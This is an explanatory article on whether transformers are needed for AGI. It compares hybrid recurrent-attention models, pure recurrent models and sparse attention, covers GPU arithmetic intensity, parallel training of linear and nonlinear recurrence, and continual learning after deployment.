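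According to *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), Shen and colleagues found in 2024 that models without softmax attention scaled much like transformers between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Average loss therefore doesn't seem to have been the problem for these models. But a model can have a good average loss and still have poor recall, because so few tokens depend on recall.

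### The Olmo Hybrid experiment

*Olmo Hybrid* is the cleanest large comparison so far. Merrill and colleagues started from Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter transformer in which three of every four layers use sliding-window attention and the fourth uses full attention. They replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, changed little else, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens.

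The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with 49% fewer. Computation fell by the same percentages, because the two models use about the same amount per token.

After pretraining, both models went through mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, and then through training on long texts. The researchers also trained both to write out their reasoning, and later to answer directly in the way people prefer. The hybrid did better on most tests of knowledge, but not on everything:

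| Stage and test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Mid-training: code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Mid-training: maths | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Mid-training: science, multiple choice | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Long texts: LBPP, a coding test | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| Reasoning: MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| Reasoning: AIME 2025, contest maths | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Reasoning: LiveCodeBench, coding | 67.8 | 65.5 |
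| Direct answers: AIME 2025 | 20.4 | 10.2 |

On RULER, a set of artificial tasks about finding and combining facts in long texts, the released hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But the hybrid used a newer method for extending a model to long texts, which removes position information from attention. With the older method that Olmo 3 used, the hybrid scored 76.9. Most of Olmo 3's layers also attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so a transformer with full attention in every layer might have scored higher.

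The weaker results on extended reasoning matter more for AGI, because the leading models depend on such reasoning. Merrill and colleagues reused training data prepared for Olmo 3 and found that scores dropped sharply with the wrong software settings. Much of this data consists of answers written by stronger models, and one guess, from Interconnects, is that a different architecture learns best from different teacher models. Neither explanation has much evidence yet. The researchers also hadn't completed the RL stage with the hybrid, so the experiment doesn't show whether the savings in pretraining remain after the full training process.

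### Five designs at up to a billion parameters

To isolate the effect of the layers, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models on identical data, with 160 tokens per parameter. The table gives each model's average bits per byte on maths, code and question answering (lower is better). Both hybrids have three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

| Design | 190M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
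| Hybrid Gated DeltaNet | 0.891 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid Mamba-2 | 0.921 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Pure Mamba-2 | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

The choice of recurrent layer mattered more than whether the model had any attention. At a billion parameters, a pure DeltaNet model beat a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. The share of attention layers mattered little. DeltaNet hybrids with attention in 50%, 25% and 12.5% of their layers scored 0.674, 0.669 and 0.675.

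In the table, pure DeltaNet's lead over the transformer fell from 0.055 at 190 million parameters to 0.025 at 760 million and 0.005 at a billion. This doesn't really support Interconnects' report that the gaps between designs held as the models grew. The sizes are approximate, so some of the decline could be noise, but another similar drop would put the transformer ahead.

The researchers also fitted the scaling law to the transformer, the DeltaNet hybrid and pure DeltaNet, using 35 measurements of each. When all five constants could vary, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the designs, so the researchers then set both exponents to 0.22 for every design. B was then 83.7 for the hybrid (95% confidence interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0). All else being equal, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens as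 the hybrid to reach the same loss.

This was the only clear difference, and it depends on assuming that the exponents are equal. At 10²² training operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower, but the interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The curves predicted the final loss of the 7-billion-parameter run to within 0.3%, which makes the hybrid's advantage more believable.

There is no such check for pure DeltaNet, and the curves and the table show opposite trends. According to the curves, a pure DeltaNet model with a billion parameters needs about 20% more tokens than a transformer to reach a given loss, while one with 70 billion needs about 40% fewer. In the table, pure DeltaNet is ahead at every size, but its lead shrinks as models grow. The two use different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither is a good basis for predicting how a pure recurrent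 model would perform at a hundred times the size.

Merrill and colleagues suggest a reason why DeltaNet might learn from fewer tokens. On their account, predicting text consists of many separate small tasks. A network that can represent a task exactly needs a modest number of examples to learn it, while one that can't must memorise the common cases, which takes more examples and perhaps more parameters.

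But one of the researchers' results doesn't fit this explanation well. Negative eigenvalues let DeltaNet track changes such as swaps, so they should have helped, yet at a billion parameters the hybrid scored about the same with them (0.669) as without them (0.667). The researchers acknowledge that something other than this extra ability may explain the better scaling.

### The largest pure recurrent models

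*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results for pure recurrent models. xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM, and several of the researchers work at NXAI, the company that develops it. They trained xLSTM models and transformers with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, in 672 runs. xLSTM had the lower loss at every computing budget they tested, from the smallest to one about 30,000 times larger.

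The best xLSTM and the best transformer of a given size had nearly the same loss. xLSTM did better for a given amount of computation because its layers use less of it to mix tokens, which allows a larger model. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the ratio of attention's computation to the rest of a transformer's is roughly n/(12w), where n is the length of the text in tokens and w is the width of the network. At 8,192 tokens, the usual length in Beck and colleagues' runs, that ratio is 67% for a width of 1,024 and 17% for a width of 4,096. So xLSTM's advantage should shrink as models get wider and grow as texts get longer.

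Pure recurrent models look worse on tests of particular abilities. Merrill and colleagues tested Falcon Mamba, a pure recurrent model with 7 billion parameters. It was trained with almost the same amount of computation as Olmo 3, and also on 6 trillion tokens. Falcon Mamba scored 64.2 on multiple-choice science questions, compared with 66.2 for Olmo 3, and 33.7 on maths, compared with 54.6. On RULER, it scored 68.2 to Olmo 3's 94.9 at a context length of 4,000 tokens, and 23.8 to 84.1 at 16,000.

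Falcon Mamba dates from 2024 and had worse training data than Olmo 3, which probably explains much of the gap in maths. Differences in data alone don't adequately explain the RULER scores, which closely match the pattern expected from the recall problem. They also don't adequately explain why hybrids, which have recurrent layers too, did far better on long texts.

The 7-billion-parameter xLSTM did even worse, scoring 36.9 on the science questions. RecurrentGemma, a slightly larger model that combines recurrence with short-range attention, scored 61.6 after training on the same number of tokens, though the training data differed here too. The xLSTM design beats transformers on average loss, but it has so far produced a rather weak model.

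These experiments support the necessity reading up to a point. Pure recurrent models can predict text about as well as transformers with the same amount of computation, at least up to 7 billion parameters. But no pure recurrent model in these comparisons matches a good transformer on long texts. The largest of them is also 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, a hybrid from November 2026, and nobody has shown whether pure recurrent models work or fail at that size.

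Researchers are still improving both the update rule and the memory. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, gave the latest version of RWKV an update rule that can track state. Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *State Space Attention*, kept softmax attention but gave it a fixed-size memory. Whenever a new chunk of text arrives, a small extra network scores each stored chunk, and the model discards the lowest-scoring one.

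In one test, the model had to repeat a marked passage from a sequence of 3,072 tokens while storing only 128 at a time. It got 98.7% right, compared with 0% when the oldest chunk was always discarded. Gated DeltaNet got 100%, so the test was not hard for a recurrent model. The largest version is still small, at 400 million parameters, and its biggest remaining gap to full attention was on RULER. A model like this uses softmax, so it isn't purely recurrent, but its memory doesn't grow with the text. It shows that a model can keep exact copies of tokens in limited storage if it can select which ones to keep.

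### Why MiniMax dropped linear attention

The Chinese company MiniMax built one of the first very large hybrids and then went back to full attention. *MiniMax-M1* describes a reasoning model with 456 billion parameters that combines softmax attention with Lightning Attention, an efficient version of linear attention. Its successor, M2, uses full attention in all 62 layers.

Sun, the head of pretraining for M2, explains the choice of full attention in the blog post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger size the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which takes several lookups in a row.

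The team then designed a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But they didn't know whether the test would still predict real performance at larger sizes, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Finding out would have taken a lot of computing power, which they had hoped to save. M1 had also had serious numerical precision problems during RL, and the software for linear attention was immature.

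Outsiders can't check how large the deficit was. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) repeats these reasons without giving scores for the linear hybrid. It does give scores for sliding-window attention, which lowered the score from 90 to 72 on one RULER task at 128,000 tokens but made almost no difference at 32,000.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* proves that a hybrid with one full-attention layer can't do two lookups in a row on long enough inputs, even if it also has thousands of linear layers. For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, "long enough" means an input whose length is a number with about 4,900 digits. The theorem therefore doesn't cover texts of a practical length, so MiniMax's trouble must have had another cause.

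One possible cause is the Lightning Attention layer, which doesn't use the delta rule. Later hybrids mostly use layers that do, so MiniMax's experience is weaker evidence about the hybrids of late 2026. It is still good evidence that a hybrid can pass the usual tests and have a serious weakness.

MiniMax soon moved away from full attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) distinguishes two ways to make attention more efficient: replacing softmax attention with a linear or recurrent layer, and keeping softmax but letting each token attend to only part of the text. MiniMax now uses the second. Its M3 model, from June 2026, has sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers, and the October successor has it in all 60.

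### What open-weight models use in late 2026

Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight* model, so its layers are public. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists the layers of dozens of these models. The table shows six from 2026 and how many KiB each new token adds to the KV cache. The same number is the total cache size in GiB at a context of 1,048,576 tokens.

| Model | Layers that mix tokens | Cache per token |
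|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 recurrent, 24 sparse attention | 33 KiB |
| NVIDIA Nemotron, 120B | 40 Mamba-2, 8 attention | 8 KiB |
| Ling, 560B | 63 recurrent, 9 attention | 10.1 KiB |
| DeepSeek V4, 1.6T | 61 compressed attention | 9.6 KiB |
| Tencent Hy4, 770B | 78 sparse attention | 93 KiB |
| GLM-5.4, about 750B | 78 sparse attention, 28 of them run twice | 93 KiB |

Developers now use hybrids for some of their main models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and about three-quarters of its token-mixing layers are recurrent. Alibaba's Qwen models have used three DeltaNet layers for every attention layer since Qwen3.5 in February. The Ling models switched from Lightning Attention to Kimi Delta Attention between April and October, which fits the idea that Lightning Attention was the weak point.

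Other developers keep attention throughout the model but reduce the computation it needs. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which several companies have adopted, a small network called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the attention layer uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At a million tokens, the layer does about a five-hundredth of its usual comparisons, but the indexer still has to scan the text and the cache still grows with it.

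DeepSeek V4 also compresses what it stores, so its cache grows more slowly than that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro has far fewer attention layers. A lab can therefore reduce the memory needed for long texts without replacing the transformer with a recurrent model.

Other designs reuse layers. A *looped transformer* passes its tokens through some of its layers more than once. GLM-5.4 has 78 layers and runs the middle 28 twice, for an effective depth of 106. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs 12 of them three times, for an effective depth of 48. Looping adds depth without adding parameters, but each extra pass takes more computation.

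Kaplan and colleagues had already found that transformers that reuse layers did slightly better for their number of parameters but needed more computation. Reusing layers, or looping, is a kind of recurrence over layers, whereas Mamba's recurrence is over tokens. A looped transformer is still a transformer because it keeps its attention and its growing cache. If it makes a fixed number of passes, it also has the usual transformer's limit on tracking changes.

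None of the 2026 models in Raschka's gallery is purely recurrent. Even the Nemotron and Ling models, which have among the lowest shares of attention, keep some. This is the most direct evidence against the no-transformer reading, which rules out hybrids. It is weaker evidence against the necessity reading, because developers keep a few attention layers when those layers are useful and use few resources, even if a model could do without them.

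Developers also haven't settled on one approach. In August the makers of GLM released a hybrid with 34 recurrent layers and 11 attention layers, and in November they released GLM-5.4, which has attention in every layer.

The layers of the leading closed models are mostly unknown, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish them. Tencent's reasoning model Hunyuan-T1 was an exception in 2025. 52nlp's *MiniMax M1技术报告英中对照版* (2025), a bilingual copy of MiniMax's M1 report, notes that it used Mamba but that Tencent had disclosed few details. Tencent's open Hy4 has attention in every layer, so a company's open models aren't a reliable guide to its closed ones, or to what it will build next. GPT-6 Astra could be an ordinary transformer, a looped one or a hybrid. If a closed model were the first AGI, outsiders couldn't judge whether it was a transformer unless its developer disclosed the layers.

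## How GPUs limit which architectures can be trained

LSTM and Mamba layers are both recurrent, but labs now train large models with Mamba layers and gave up on classical LSTMs years ago. Much of the difference comes from how efficiently GPUs can run their calculations.

### Arithmetic intensity

Before a GPU can do arithmetic on numbers, it has to fetch them from memory, and the fetching is often the slower part. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* compares the two with a ratio:

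arithmetic intensity = operations / bytes moved to or from memory

Each chip has a break-even value, which is its peak number of operations per second divided by the number of bytes it can move per second. A computation that does fewer operations per byte than this is limited by memory speed, and the arithmetic units spend part of their time idle. NVIDIA's H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so its break-even value is about 295 operations per byte. According to *Thinking in Bandwidth*, the value for an ordinary 32-core processor is about 10.

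Suppose a layer multiplies a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a single vector. The matrix has 16.8 million entries, which take up 33.6 million bytes at two bytes each. Each entry needs one multiplication and one addition, so there are 33.6 million operations, and the arithmetic intensity is about 1 operation per byte. On an H100, fetching the matrix takes 10 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

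If the layer multiplies the same matrix by 512 vectors at once, the chip still fetches the matrix only once. Including the vectors, it moves 41.9 million bytes and does 17.2 billion operations, an intensity of 410 operations per byte. The arithmetic is now slower than the data transfer and takes 17 microseconds, so the chip does 512 times as much work in less than twice the time it needed for one vector.

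Newer chips also favour work that does many operations for each byte moved to or from memory. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast* puts NVIDIA's B200 at roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second, and the research firm SemiAnalysis puts memory bandwidth for that generation of chips at up to 8 trillion bytes per second. At those rates, a program must do about 250 operations per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic units fully busy.

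### Why an LSTM trains slowly

The simplest classical recurrent network updates its memory h with

hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

where W is a matrix of weights, xₜ comes from the current token, and tanh squashes each number to between −1 and 1. An LSTM adds gates, but it has the same problem: the GPU can't start on token 100 until it has finished token 99.

A GPU can process several texts at once, which gives it several vectors to multiply by W at each step. But *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a GPU training a large model rarely has enough memory for 16 or more texts at once. The H100's matrix units work on blocks of 16 rows, so with four texts, 75% of the operations in each step are done on padding.

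For four texts of 4,096 tokens each and a W of the size used above, an LSTM's 4,096 steps take at least 41 milliseconds if the H100 fetches W again at every step. A transformer in training has all four texts from the start, so it can compute the queries for all 16,384 tokens in one matrix product, which takes about 0.6 milliseconds. The keys and values take two more products of that size, and comparing queries with keys is also a matrix product. On a long text, attention does far more arithmetic than an LSTM, but in the form that GPUs handle best.

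Programmers can speed up the LSTM by splitting its memory into blocks, each with a weight matrix small enough to stay next to the arithmetic units. This avoids most of the weight fetching, but the steps still have to run in order.

The transformer loses this advantage during text generation, because it produces one token at a time, as an LSTM does, and also has to reread its growing cache. Its advantage on GPUs is therefore mainly in training.

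### How linear recurrences escape

A recurrent layer can also train in parallel if its update is linear in the old memory. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) explains the basic method, the *associative scan*, for a memory of one number:

vₜ = αₜvₜ₋₁ + βₜ

Each token is an instruction to multiply the memory by α and then add β. Two consecutive instructions can be merged into one of the same kind, because multiplying by α₁ and adding β₁, then multiplying by α₂ and adding β₂, is the same as multiplying by α₂α₁ and adding α₂β₁ + β₂. The GPU can therefore merge instructions before the memory's contents have been computed.

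Suppose the memory starts at 4 and four tokens have the (α, β) pairs (0.5, 2), (1, 3), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 4). One step at a time, the memory goes to 4, 7, 4.5 and 6.25. The scan needs two rounds:

- In the first round, it merges tokens 1 and 2 into (0.5, 5) and, at the same time, tokens 3 and 4 into (0.25, 4.5).
- In the second, it merges those two results into (0.125, 5.75), which covers all four tokens. At the same time, it merges (0.5, 5) with token 3 to get (0.25, 3.5), which covers the first three.

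Applying these to the starting value of 4 gives 0.25 × 4 + 3.5 = 4.5 after token 3 and 0.125 × 4 + 5.75 = 6.25 after token 4, as before. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 4,096 tokens take about 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps.

The original Mamba can train this way, but a plain scan writes out the whole memory at every token, which takes a lot of space when the memory is a large matrix. In Olmo Hybrid, the memory of each Gated DeltaNet layer holds 553,000 numbers, so writing it out at every token of a 4,096-token text would take about 4.5 gigabytes per layer.

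Later designs use the *chunkwise* form instead. The layer divides the text into chunks of, say, 64 tokens. For linear attention, the output at a token t is

oₜ = Sqₜ + Σ (qₜ · kᵢ)vᵢ, summed over the tokens i in the same chunk, up to t

Here S is the memory at the start of the chunk. The first term covers everything before the chunk, and the second is attention within the chunk, without the softmax. In the earlier three-token example for linear attention, suppose the first two tokens form one chunk, so the memory after it is (10, 20). The third token has the key (1, 1), the value 30 and the query (2, 1). The memory contributes 10 × 2 + 20 × 1 = 40 and the token itself contributes 3 × 30 = 90, for a total of 130, as before.

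For a whole chunk, both terms are matrix products, and only S passes from one chunk to the next. A text of 4,096 tokens takes 64 sequential steps, each with reasonable arithmetic intensity. Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) note in *ParaTTT* that the method is exact and that it also works for layers with gates and the delta rule, because their updates are linear in the memory too.

### What a linear update gives up

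*PRISM* (2026) states that, for a scan to work, a token's effect on the memory (here its α and β) can depend on the token but not on what the memory already contains. A classical recurrent network breaks this condition. Two steps of tanh(0.5h + 1) combine into tanh(0.5 tanh(0.5h + 1) + 1), which can't be written as tanh(ah + b) for any a and b. The merged instruction gets longer with every token, so merging saves nothing.

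The restriction hurts performance in practice. Mishra and colleagues trained small models to track rearrangements of three objects over 128 steps, then tested them on up to 512. Gated DeltaNet didn't learn the task. Some rearrangements take two swaps, and it can make only one per token, even with negative eigenvalues. A version that makes two swaps per token was nearly perfect up to 256 steps and then got worse. A GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and the researchers' own nonlinear layer stayed above 99.5% throughout. This fits the earlier result that a linear update can't correct small errors in its memory.

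### Training nonlinear recurrence in parallel

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel at a useful size. The technique, developed at Apple from earlier work on smaller models, applies Newton's method to the whole text at once. It starts with a guess for the memory at every token, then replaces the nonlinear update at each token with a linear approximation around that guess. This gives a linear recurrence, which a scan can solve, and the solution becomes the next guess.

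For example, suppose the update is hₜ = 1 + 0.1hₜ₋₁², starting from h₀ = 0. The first three values are 1, 1.1 and 1.121. The initial guess is 1 for all three. Near 1, the update is roughly 1.1 + 0.2(h − 1), which gives 1.1 and 1.12 for the second and third values. A second round, with the update approximated around the new values, gives exactly 1.1 and 1.121.

In the worst case, the method needs as many rounds as there are tokens, which would make it pointless. But three rounds were always enough for the networks Danieli and colleagues trained, and the parallel version ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step one. They trained simplified LSTMs and GRUs with up to 7 billion parameters and measured their *perplexity*, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so lower is better. At the largest size, Mamba-2 scored 8.62, the LSTM 9.16, the GRU 9.19 and a transformer 9.55.

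The comparison gives only limited evidence of a comeback for these designs, which date from 1997 and 2014. The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with over 800 for Olmo 3. All four scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, so the experiment is a weak test of knowledge or reasoning.

The networks are also simplified versions of the classical ones. The straight-line approximation needs a matrix at each token that records how every number in the new memory depends on every number in the old one. With 4,096 numbers and 4,096 tokens, these matrices would take up 137 gigabytes for one layer and one text, and an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. Danieli and colleagues therefore let each number in the memory depend only on its own previous value, and used other layers to mix the numbers. Mishra and colleagues argue that this removes much of what makes nonlinear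 recurrence powerful. Some of that power remains, since a single simplified layer still scored 100% on parity, while Mamba-2 and a transformer did no better than chance.

Mishra and colleagues instead computed the steps one after another. They made the memory a matrix, so each step is a small matrix product that fits the GPU's matrix units without padding, even when the GPU processes few texts at once. At 7 billion parameters, hybrids with these layers had perplexity 0.4 to 0.5 points lower than Gated DeltaNet hybrids, with recurrent memories a third of the size. The layers are slow to train, but swapping one into a hybrid in place of a single recurrent layer gave similar gains in accuracy and kept training speed within 6% of the original hybrid's.

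Loo and colleagues study a third kind of nonlinear memory, a small neural network that the layer adjusts by gradient descent as it reads. Earlier versions computed the adjustments for a whole block of tokens from the weights at the start of the block, which ignored what the network learned within the block. Loo and colleagues start with a guess at all the adjustments and refine it with the chunkwise method. With two refinements on texts of about 4,000 tokens, this part of the calculation ran 32 times as fast as the older method with the same error, and a model with 340 million parameters trained 4.9 times as fast overall. At 1.3 billion parameters, the design matched or beat Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2.

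*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) provides some theory behind these results. It shows that the number of sequential steps can grow as only the square of the logarithm of the sequence length if the system is predictable, meaning roughly that small errors in its state die out. For 4,096 tokens, that is on the order of 144 steps. In a chaotic system, small errors grow, and the parallel method helps little.

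Many designs still lack fast software. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) shows how to combine Newton's method with chunked processing for its own nonlinear layer, but all its experiments processed one token at a time. *Parallel Recursive LSTM* (2026) combines states in a tree, which avoids the repeated guessing of Newton's method but requires a different network.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if it isn't the best idea. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying matrices, and the field took deep networks seriously only about three decades later. GPUs, which were designed for video games, made these networks practical. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor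 cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker also suggests that capsule networks, a design for computer vision, may have lost out because of hardware. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so chipmakers optimise for models that already sell. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design too, for example by writing software for new kinds of chips before they are widely available. But an untested architecture gives a chipmaker little reason to take the risk.

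*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers and suggests that text diffusion may be the neglected alternative. Recurrence is a better test of the argument, because text diffusion fills in many positions at once, which suits GPUs well, and most diffusion models are transformers anyway.

Hooker concedes that these cases are hard to judge, because nobody can see how the losing idea would have done on other chips. Counting operations instead of hours gives an approximate answer, because it leaves out how fast the GPU runs each design. By that measure, the LSTMs in Gundlach and colleagues' study still needed 8 to 29 times as much computation as a transformer, so slow execution on GPUs was not the only reason LSTMs lost.

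Even this result may partly reflect the hardware. Mishra and colleagues attribute the poor performance of classical recurrent networks to their small memories, not to the nonlinear update. An LSTM's memory is a single vector, and W grows with the square of the vector's length, so a large memory needs a W too big to fit next to the arithmetic units. When the researchers gave a nonlinear layer a larger memory without adding parameters, it predicted text better.

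GPUs don't particularly favour the transformer over linear recurrence. The research institute Ai2 trained Olmo Hybrid, which combines the two, on 512 GPUs at the same speed as the transformer Olmo 3, and the hybrid needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss. If the transformer had become dominant only because it suited GPUs best, a design that suits them equally well and needs fewer tokens should be replacing it, and in many open-weight models it partly has.

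The preference for parallel training also has causes beyond the design of GPUs. Merrill and colleagues point out that a network able to solve every problem in the class P could not process long texts efficiently in parallel on any chip, unless a widely held conjecture is false. A chip with much faster memory would make each step of an LSTM faster, but the steps would still have to run in order.

On this evidence, GPUs probably favored the better design when transformers replaced LSTMs, but they also held back nonlinear recurrence, which might otherwise have become competitive much sooner. Nobody has trained a nonlinear recurrent model at the scale of the leading systems, so its potential is unknown. Even if AGI needs nonlinear recurrence, the recipe reading could still be true, because researchers can now train nonlinear recurrent models with 7 billion parameters on GPUs.

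### The software lag

Hooker argues that existing software also favors some ideas over others, and it has put hybrids at a disadvantage. Hybrids should have their largest advantage in reinforcement learning (RL), because the model has to generate a huge number of long answers and a small cache lets each GPU work on more of them at once. Yet Interconnects reported in March 2026 that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid took more computation to train with RL than the ordinary Olmo 3.

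Rounding errors can build up in a recurrent layer because it rewrites its memory at every token, whereas attention stores each key and value once and doesn't change it. In one common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If a layer adds 0.001 to a memory of 1 at each of a thousand tokens, every sum rounds back to 1, so the memory ends at 1 instead of 2.

Merrill and colleagues ran the hybrid with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for generating text. Its scores fell sharply unless they turned off compilation, which speeds up a model by merging and rearranging its operations. They suspect that the rearranged arithmetic rounds slightly differently, and that the differences compound in the recurrent memory. When they stored that memory in 32 bits, the scores with compilation on were similar to those with it off, which supports this explanation.

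Without compilation, the hybrid was slower than Olmo 3. On texts of about 32,000 tokens, a machine with eight GPUs generated 654 tokens per second with the hybrid and 1,247 with Olmo 3. With compilation, the hybrid generated 1,499.

Merrill and colleagues add that later changes to the vLLM code recovered much of the gap, and another table in their paper lists the hybrid at 1,066 tokens per second without compilation. The same table projects 58,900 GPU-hours for an RL run with the uncompiled hybrid and 73,800 with Olmo 3, which seems to contradict Interconnects. The uncompiled hybrid was about 15% slower per machine, but its total is lower because it needs only 64 GPUs to hold a batch of answers, while Olmo 3 needs 96. However, the projected running time is based on the speed of each machine, regardless of how many share the work, so the table probably overstates the hybrid's advantage.

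Interconnects expected the tools to take another three to six months to mature, and that was about right. Qwen3.5 is another hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, and in August vLLM (2026) described its software for running the model across separate groups of GPUs as mature. On NVIDIA's latest chips, new code for the Gated DeltaNet layers ran up to 5.78 times as fast as the old code, although in one test it sped up prompt processing by only 13% overall. The developers had also fixed two bugs that reduced accuracy to zero when an important scheduling feature was on.

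The lag is therefore largely fixed for running hybrids, but it is less clear whether it is fixed for RL, which vLLM's tests didn't cover. Official support isn't a reliable sign of a fix, since PyTorch announced in November 2025 that vLLM fully supported hybrids, months before the trouble with Olmo Hybrid.

Large companies can write their own software, so immature public tools limit them less than they limit academic researchers. In the same March post, Interconnects guessed there was about an even chance that one of the three leading closed model families already used recurrent layers.

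## Learning after training ends and from little data

A language model's weights stay fixed once people start using it, whether it is a transformer or a hybrid, so the model learns nothing from its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it.

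The strongest argument for a brain-like learning algorithm starts here:

- People pick up lasting skills on the job, often from a few examples.
- Deployed language models can't do this, because their weights are fixed.
- An AGI must be able to do it.
- AGI therefore needs a different learning algorithm, and the brain has the only one known to work.

### Patel, Sutton and Byrnes

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel described working for over 100 hours on small tools based on language models to help produce the show, and concluded that it is hard to get normal humanlike work out of these models. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the lack of continual learning was the first reason Patel gave for expecting AGI later than many people at the labs do.

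Rich Sutton objects to what language models learn from. In his view, pretraining teaches a model what a person would write next, which is different from what will happen if the model acts. An animal acts, sees what follows, corrects its expectations, and never stops doing so. In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way to do this, *temporal-difference learning*. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of the total reward to expect from each situation s, and corrects it after every step:

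V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward from that step, s′ is the new situation and α is the learning rate. Suppose a driver expects the trip home to take 30 minutes, but hits a traffic jam after 10 minutes and now expects another 35. Counting minutes instead of reward, the bracket is 10 + 35 − 30 = 15. With α = 0.1, the estimate for the trip rises to 31.5 minutes before the driver gets home. The brain's dopamine system runs on the same algorithm, according to Transformer.

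RL on checkable tasks answers part of Sutton's objection, because a failed test is a real consequence of what the model wrote. But labs do this training before release, so the model still stops learning when people start to use it.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, gives the most detailed version of this argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He distinguishes keeping track of information, which a longer memory helps with, from building new knowledge. He argues that a group of human geniuses sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of 100 years would develop entirely new sciences, and he doesn't think language models with fixed weights could do the same, however much text they could hold in memory.

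He also argues that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the next move of a program that is learning the Atari game Breakout over a million steps, and the transformer's weights are then frozen. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce in its temporary internal activity what the program does by changing its own weights millions of times. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to get the results of a large learning algorithm is to run that algorithm.

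A commenter pointed to a paper in which a transformer trained on records of reinforcement learning (RL) seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes proposed cutting off the records before the RL agent reached its best play, then checking whether the transformer improved beyond anything it had seen. The commenter conceded that the graph they were discussing didn't show such improvement.

Byrnes takes the brain as proof that a better algorithm exists. The brain's basic design is compact enough for the genome to specify, yet it has let people learn to farm, do mathematics and build rockets. He considers the brain's learning a form of *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which the learner predicts the results of possible actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do.

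### Learning without changing the weights

A model with fixed weights can still learn from its context window, which is the text it can process at once. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) put invented facts in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model gave acceptable answers to 91% of questions about these facts, compared with 4% when the prompt did not include them.

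This learning disappears when the conversation ends, and the context window is finite. A person reading 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through a million tokens in about a week. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises Amodei's view that in-context learning will fall between human short-term and long-term learning. That is plausible for what an employee learns in the first week, but less plausible for what they learn in the first year.

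Notes can preserve some of what a model learns beyond a single context window. When a window fills up, models already write a summary and continue from it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that a note can serve the same purpose for a later session, and that labs already train models to write good summaries. It predicts that notes will become quite useful as a form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

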